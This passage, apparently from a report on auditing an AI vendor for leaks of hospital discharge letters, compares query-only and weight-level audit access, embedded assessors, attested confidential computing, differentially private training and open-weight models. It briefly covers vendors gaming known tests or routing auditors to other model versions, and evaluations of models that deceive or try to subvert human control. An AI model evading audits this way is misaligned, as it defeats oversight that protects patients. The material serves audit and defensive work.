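The hospital can keep its evidence in one file and mark each item as tested by the hospital, attested by an outside auditor, or promised by the vendor. A vendor's own measurement counts as promised until someone independent checks it.

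| Question | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Do ordinary requests bring out archived letters? | 3,000 requests in December 2026, no leak found | Tested, for similar requests and that version |
| Does the hospital's system prompt leak? | Planted codes, with a positive control | Tested |
| Can another account retrieve the hospital's text? | Planted codes and a cache audit | Tested, for those two routes |
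| Does the software remove identifiers before sending? | Hand check of a random sample of outgoing letters | Tested |
| Does the vendor restrict staff access? | SOC 2 Type II report | Attested, for the audit period |
| Does the vendor manage security and AI risks systematically? | ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 certificates | Attested, within their stated scope |
| Does the vendor delete letters on time? | Contract and account settings | Promised, unless the auditor tested deletion |
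| Does the vendor train on prompts? | Contract, EU summary and planted canaries | Promised, until a newly trained model allows a test |
| Does the model memorize little? | Vendor's model report | Promised |
| Did the vendor collect the 500 exposed letters? | Vendor's written answer | Promised |

Each item needs an expiry date. Test results expire when the model or the hospital's own setup changes, the SOC 2 report expires a year after the period it covers ends, and contract terms expire whenever the vendor updates them.

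The file can also guide spending. If the vendor has only promised deletion, the hospital could pay for better software to remove identifiers, since a letter that the vendor keeps too long does less harm without the patient's name. If the vendor won't answer the question about the 500 letters, the hospital should record the date of the request and the refusal, and plan for the possibility that the vendor has them.

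## Deeper access for examiners and technical guarantees

Four of the ten answers in the hospital's file are promises from the vendor. An examiner who could study the model's weights and search its training data might replace some of those promises with findings. If the vendor refuses this access, certain hardware and training methods can reduce how much the hospital has to take on trust.

### The argument against text-only audits

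*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send inputs and read outputs. It surveys other research and contains no leak test of its own, but most of its premises apply to leakage.

There are far too many possible inputs for anyone to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about the inputs they didn't test. The hospital's 3,000 clean replies, for example, could not rule out a rare prompt that makes the model print a patient's record half the time.

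Auditors who work from outside also can't study the parts of a system separately. If the service refuses to continue a discharge letter, they can't remove the filter to see what the model would have written.

The results of querying a model depend on which inputs the auditors choose, and a vendor who knows the test can change the output on those inputs without fixing the flaw. For example, a vendor could pass a test built on *Harry Potter* by blocking requests to recite the book, without changing the model's weights. Querying also gives little help with repairs. An auditor who extracts a real phone number can't tell whether the training data contained one copy of it or 500, which the vendor would need to know to fix the leak.

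Deeper access also makes stronger attacks possible. With the weights, software can calculate which changes to a prompt would make the model more likely to produce a chosen text, instead of trying changes blindly. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models this way on an open model, then transferred them.

The table applies the argument to the hospital's letters.

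| Access | What it could settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | How likely the model is to continue a letter after a given prompt | Whether another prompt works better, and whether the letter was in the training data |
| Weights | The same for a fixed version, without filters and after fine-tuning | What the live service lets through, and whether the letter was in the training data |
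| Training data | Whether a letter is in it, and how many copies | Whether the model memorized the letter |
| Documents and logs | How the vendor collected its data, how long it keeps prompts and what its own tests found | Anything the vendor did not record |

With the weights, an examiner can run each of the hospital's 20,000 letters through the model once and calculate the probability, however small, of every continuation. This can take far less computation than repeated sampling.

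A search of the training data could settle the question about the 500 letters on the contractor's server, but no prompt can. The examiner should search both the data the vendor collected and the version it prepared for training, because the vendor may have removed or rewritten the letters during preparation.

### The argument for outside querying

Cen and Alur consider querying the minimum an auditor needs, but they also see advantages in it over other kinds of access. Querying gives an auditor evidence about the finished model itself. Training data alone can't show how that model behaves, because the same data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the training method.

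Querying also reveals few trade secrets and lets auditors test situations that have not yet arisen. They can keep the same procedure when the vendor changes the model's design, so they can repeat tests cheaply and compare vendors.

Cen and Alur also say that the results are sure to match the system's behaviour in use, unlike interviews with staff, who can misreport what they do. This is too optimistic for a managed model, since the vendor can route an auditor's requests to another version or apply different filters. Cen and Alur themselves list preventing such manipulation as an open problem.

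The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that querying is not always enough and mention that privacy audits may need more, but they think access to the whole training process is often unnecessary.

They also explain why the burden of proof matters. Let p* be the highest chance of extracting any of the hospital's letters in one try, and suppose a regulator sets a limit of 1 in 10,000. The auditor can start from either of two presumptions:

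- The vendor complies (p* ≤ 0.0001) unless the evidence shows otherwise.
- The vendor does not comply (p* > 0.0001) unless the evidence shows otherwise.

A vendor has no reason to open its systems if the auditor presumes compliance, because even a small clean test leaves that presumption in place. If the auditor presumes a violation, the vendor has to supply evidence of compliance. With only the model's text output, that would take about 30,000 tries without a leak for each of 20,000 letters, or 600 million requests, and the result would cover only the prompts tested. The vendor would then have good reason to give the auditor access to the weights. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion has a similar effect, because a developer that calls its model anonymous must be able to show that it is.

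Casper and colleagues have the stronger case on leaks of training data, because the most important questions there concern rare text and the dataset's contents. But an examiner who has the weights should still query the live service, since the weights don't include its filters, caches or hidden instructions.

### Trade secrets and security

Vendors worry that an auditor could leak the weights or reveal how they train their models. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial model. Training data may also contain other people's personal details, which an audit would expose to more readers. While lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to check a system's performance than access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

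Casper and colleagues describe several safeguards. A vendor can run the auditor's programs on the model without handing over the weights. It can also give the auditor mock versions of the model and data for developing tests, then run those tests on the real ones. Auditors who need unrestricted access can work in a secure room at the vendor's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules can add penalties for leaks, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues suspect that a vendor's employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit those employees.

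These safeguards are imperfect because some calculations inside the model reveal enough to reconstruct its weights. The vendor therefore needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone has to settle any dispute.

A leak audit can produce very little output, which makes it easier to secure. An auditor could turn each run of 20 words in the 500 letters into a digital fingerprint, write a program that searches for the fingerprints, and test it on mock data. The vendor would run the program on the real training data under the auditor's supervision and return only the number of matches. The hospital would learn whether the vendor had its letters, and the auditor would learn almost nothing else about the dataset.

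### Courts and regulators

Courts have already made vendors open their training data to inspection. In September 2024, OpenAI and authors suing it for copyright infringement agreed on rules for inspecting the data at OpenAI's San Francisco office. The authors' experts could use a secured computer without an internet connection, but they could not bring in phones or copy any of the data.

Such inspections can go wrong. In November 2024, lawyers for The New York Times and other publishers told a court that they had spent over 150 hours searching OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased their results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names. OpenAI disputed the account and blamed a change that the publishers had requested.

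Litigation can also expose users. In the same dispute, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details. The hospital could seek an inspection only as part of a lawsuit, and a confidentiality order might prevent it from publishing the findings.

Under EU privacy law, national authorities can demand access to personal data and to the equipment that processes it without having to sue. They still need good tests, and in June 2025 France's CNIL announced a project to build some. The project, PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models), brings the CNIL together with the country's cybersecurity agency, a government digital unit and researchers led by the institute Inria. The partners planned to spend 18 months on a software library for testing whether models reveal personal data, and to release at least part of it as open source. Shared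 software would make results easier to compare, but it wouldn't give testers any access that the vendor withholds.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

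The Act sets no maximum rate of memorization, so the Commission would probably address leakage through other duties, such as those on the training-data summary or copyright. The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice commits signatories to safeguards against output that unlawfully reproduces protected training text. A hospital can send its evidence to a regulator but can't order an inspection.

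### Embedded assessors

Some vendors have begun to let outside examiners work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees can use internal tools with roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

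The assessors' access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The hospital may be glad that its letters are off limits, but this also makes it hard for the assessors to check what Anthropic does with them.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to the announcement, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can receive model checkpoints (saved versions of the weights), source code and training data if their work requires it. An examiner with this access could test very well for data leakage, but none of the four has that task.

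Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work on whether models try to subvert human control. Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, and METR looks for misbehaviour in a large training run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week assessment, starting in early December, of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception. At Anthropic, METR has reviewed the risk of harmful model behaviour and the speed of AI research, while SecureBio reviews chemical and biological risks. None of this published work examines whether customers' data or training text leaks.

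The vendors keep some control over what assessors publish:

| Assessor | Vendor | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | No veto. Anthropic can require redactions in preset categories and decides what belongs in them |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
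| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions affected them. All three assessors can tell readers about such limits. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

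In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that OpenAI's assessors have narrow tasks, no access to internal Slack messages and limited contact with staff. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Contact with staff would also help in a leak audit, since an engineer may know of a copy of customers' prompts that isn't documented.

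*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense for leaks because an early report could help attackers extract the data.

In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) pointed out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. To assess leakage, for example, an assessor could take 10,000 personal records that each appear once in the training data, measure how many are easy to extract, and check whether the vendor deletes customers' prompts on time. The vendor could publish both results without revealing how it trains its models.

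### Attested confidential computing

Encryption protects a discharge letter on its way to the vendor, but the server normally has to decrypt the letter before the model can process it. Confidential computing is meant to stop anyone, including the vendor's administrators, from reading the letter while it is decrypted on the server. It relies on attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which software is running.

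Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, is a deployed example. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. When a server starts, it computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads. Changing even one character of the software changes the fingerprint.
2. A security chip in the server signs the fingerprint together with the server's public encryption key. Apple certifies the chip's signing key during manufacture.
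3. The phone verifies the signature and looks for the fingerprint in a public log of approved software. Apple can add entries to this log but can't secretly change old ones.
4. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the request so that only approved servers can decrypt it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The server sends back its reply and deletes the request.

The first four steps establish which software is running, but not that it deletes anything. Apple publishes the software so that outside researchers can check this. The customer still has to trust Apple, which makes the chip, certifies it and runs the service. In commercial clouds, Intel or AMD typically certifies the processor and Nvidia certifies the AI chip, so the cloud company can't be the only one vouching for its system.

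A hospital that buys such a service should have its own software check the signatures and compare the fingerprint with that of a version that someone it trusts has inspected. The software should also send a fresh random number for the server to include in the signed evidence. Otherwise, someone could replay an attestation from before a change.

The protection can fail. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that signing keys could be extracted from Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key can forge attestations, though extracting one requires physical access to a server. The intruder at NEAR AI could have read even requests sent in the company's confidential mode, so the hospital should ask which parts of a request's route the attestation covers.

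Attestation also can't show what the model has memorized. The fingerprint of a weights file shows only whether the file has changed. If the 500 letters are in the weights, the hospital can have perfect proof that it is using the approved model, and that model can still output one of them. Attestation is still useful to a tester, because the hospital would know whether the model it tested in September is still running in December.

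### Differentially private training

Differential privacy addresses what the weights contain. The usual training method limits how far any one example can move the weights, then adds random noise. In each step, the software computes an update gᵢ for every example i in a batch of B examples and combines them:

update = (1/B) · [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise],

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the size of the example's update and C is the maximum. If C is 1 and an unusual letter produces an update of size 5, the software scales it down to 1. The noise then makes it hard to tell whether the letter was in the batch at all. More noise gives a smaller ε, but it also makes the model learn less.

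In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion parameters that it trained with differential privacy from the start. Google stated a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Under this guarantee, if a model trained without a certain sequence would print a secret from it with a probability of one in a billion, training on the sequence can raise that probability to at most about 7.5 in a billion.

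Because the guarantee applies to individual sequences rather than patients, a medical history that appears in ten sequences has an effective ε of 20. The multiplier is then nearly 500 million, which gives almost no protection. The guarantee also doesn't make predictable text, such as a stock phrase, hard to extract.

In Google's own test with 50-token prefixes and suffixes, VaultGemma showed no detectable memorization, but its privacy protection lowered its quality. It scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without this protection. On a set of hard science questions where guessing gives about 25%, VaultGemma scored 26.5%, compared with 38.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Google said VaultGemma was comparable in usefulness to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

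An outsider can sometimes disprove a privacy claim. For any test of whether a record was in the training data, differential privacy requires that

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε · false-positive rate + δ.

Suppose Google let an auditor plant 100 canaries in the training data, one copy of each, with every canary drawn at random from its own list of 100 strings. If the canaries had no effect on the model, about one would rank first in its list by chance. If the claimed ε = 2 holds, the expected number is at most about seven. If 30 ranked first, the claim would almost certainly be false. If only two did, the claim might be true, or the auditor's ranking method might be too weak to show that it is false.

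Such checks are worthwhile because programmers make mistakes. In 2022, Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested a published training method with a claimed ε of 0.21 and showed that the true ε was above 2.7.

A customer of a managed model can hardly test the vendor's privacy claim alone. Text-only tests usually need many copies of a canary, but 12 copies raise the effective ε from 2 to 24, and then even a perfect detection rate wouldn't contradict the claim. The vendor would have to let an auditor plant single copies of canaries and rank them with log-probabilities, or at least inspect the training code. The hospital should also ask whether the guarantee covers every stage of training, since a model can memorize text in any unprotected stage.

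### Running an open-weight model

The hospital could instead download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. Patients' letters would then never reach a model vendor, and no vendor could change the model, add a filter or start keeping prompts. The hospital would have to secure its own logs and pay for the hardware.

Many tests that are impossible on GPT-6 Astra become possible. The hospital can use greedy decoding, calculate the exact probability of any letter and use the weights to search for better prompts. It can also fine-tune a copy to undo chat training and repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model.

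If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own letters, it can also use differential privacy and treat all of a patient's letters as one record. This gives the patient the full guarantee, however many letters there are. The guarantee doesn't cover anything the model learned before the hospital downloaded it.

That earlier training remains the main unknown. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, so the hospital can't find out whether the 500 letters were in it. Exact probabilities don't show this conclusively either, because Zhang and colleagues' objection to membership inference still applies. The hospital also can't search for strangers' data without knowing what to look for.

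A few developers also publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does this for its OLMo models and offers OLMoTrace, a tool that finds long exact matches between a model's reply and its training data. If an OLMo model printed a phone number, the hospital could search the data for it and count the copies. A match would show that the number was in the data, though the model might still have inferred it from the prompt.

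Attackers may also find it easier to extract text from an open-weight model than from a managed one, because they can download the weights and run the model without filters or query limits. The hospital can put a filter in front of its own copy, but that won't stop an attacker from extracting memorized text from another copy.

If the hospital rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, it loses much of the benefit. The company could keep prompts or run a different version, so the hospital would again need a contract or attestation. Tests on a downloaded copy would still show what those weights can reveal, but not what the host's service does with a patient's letter.
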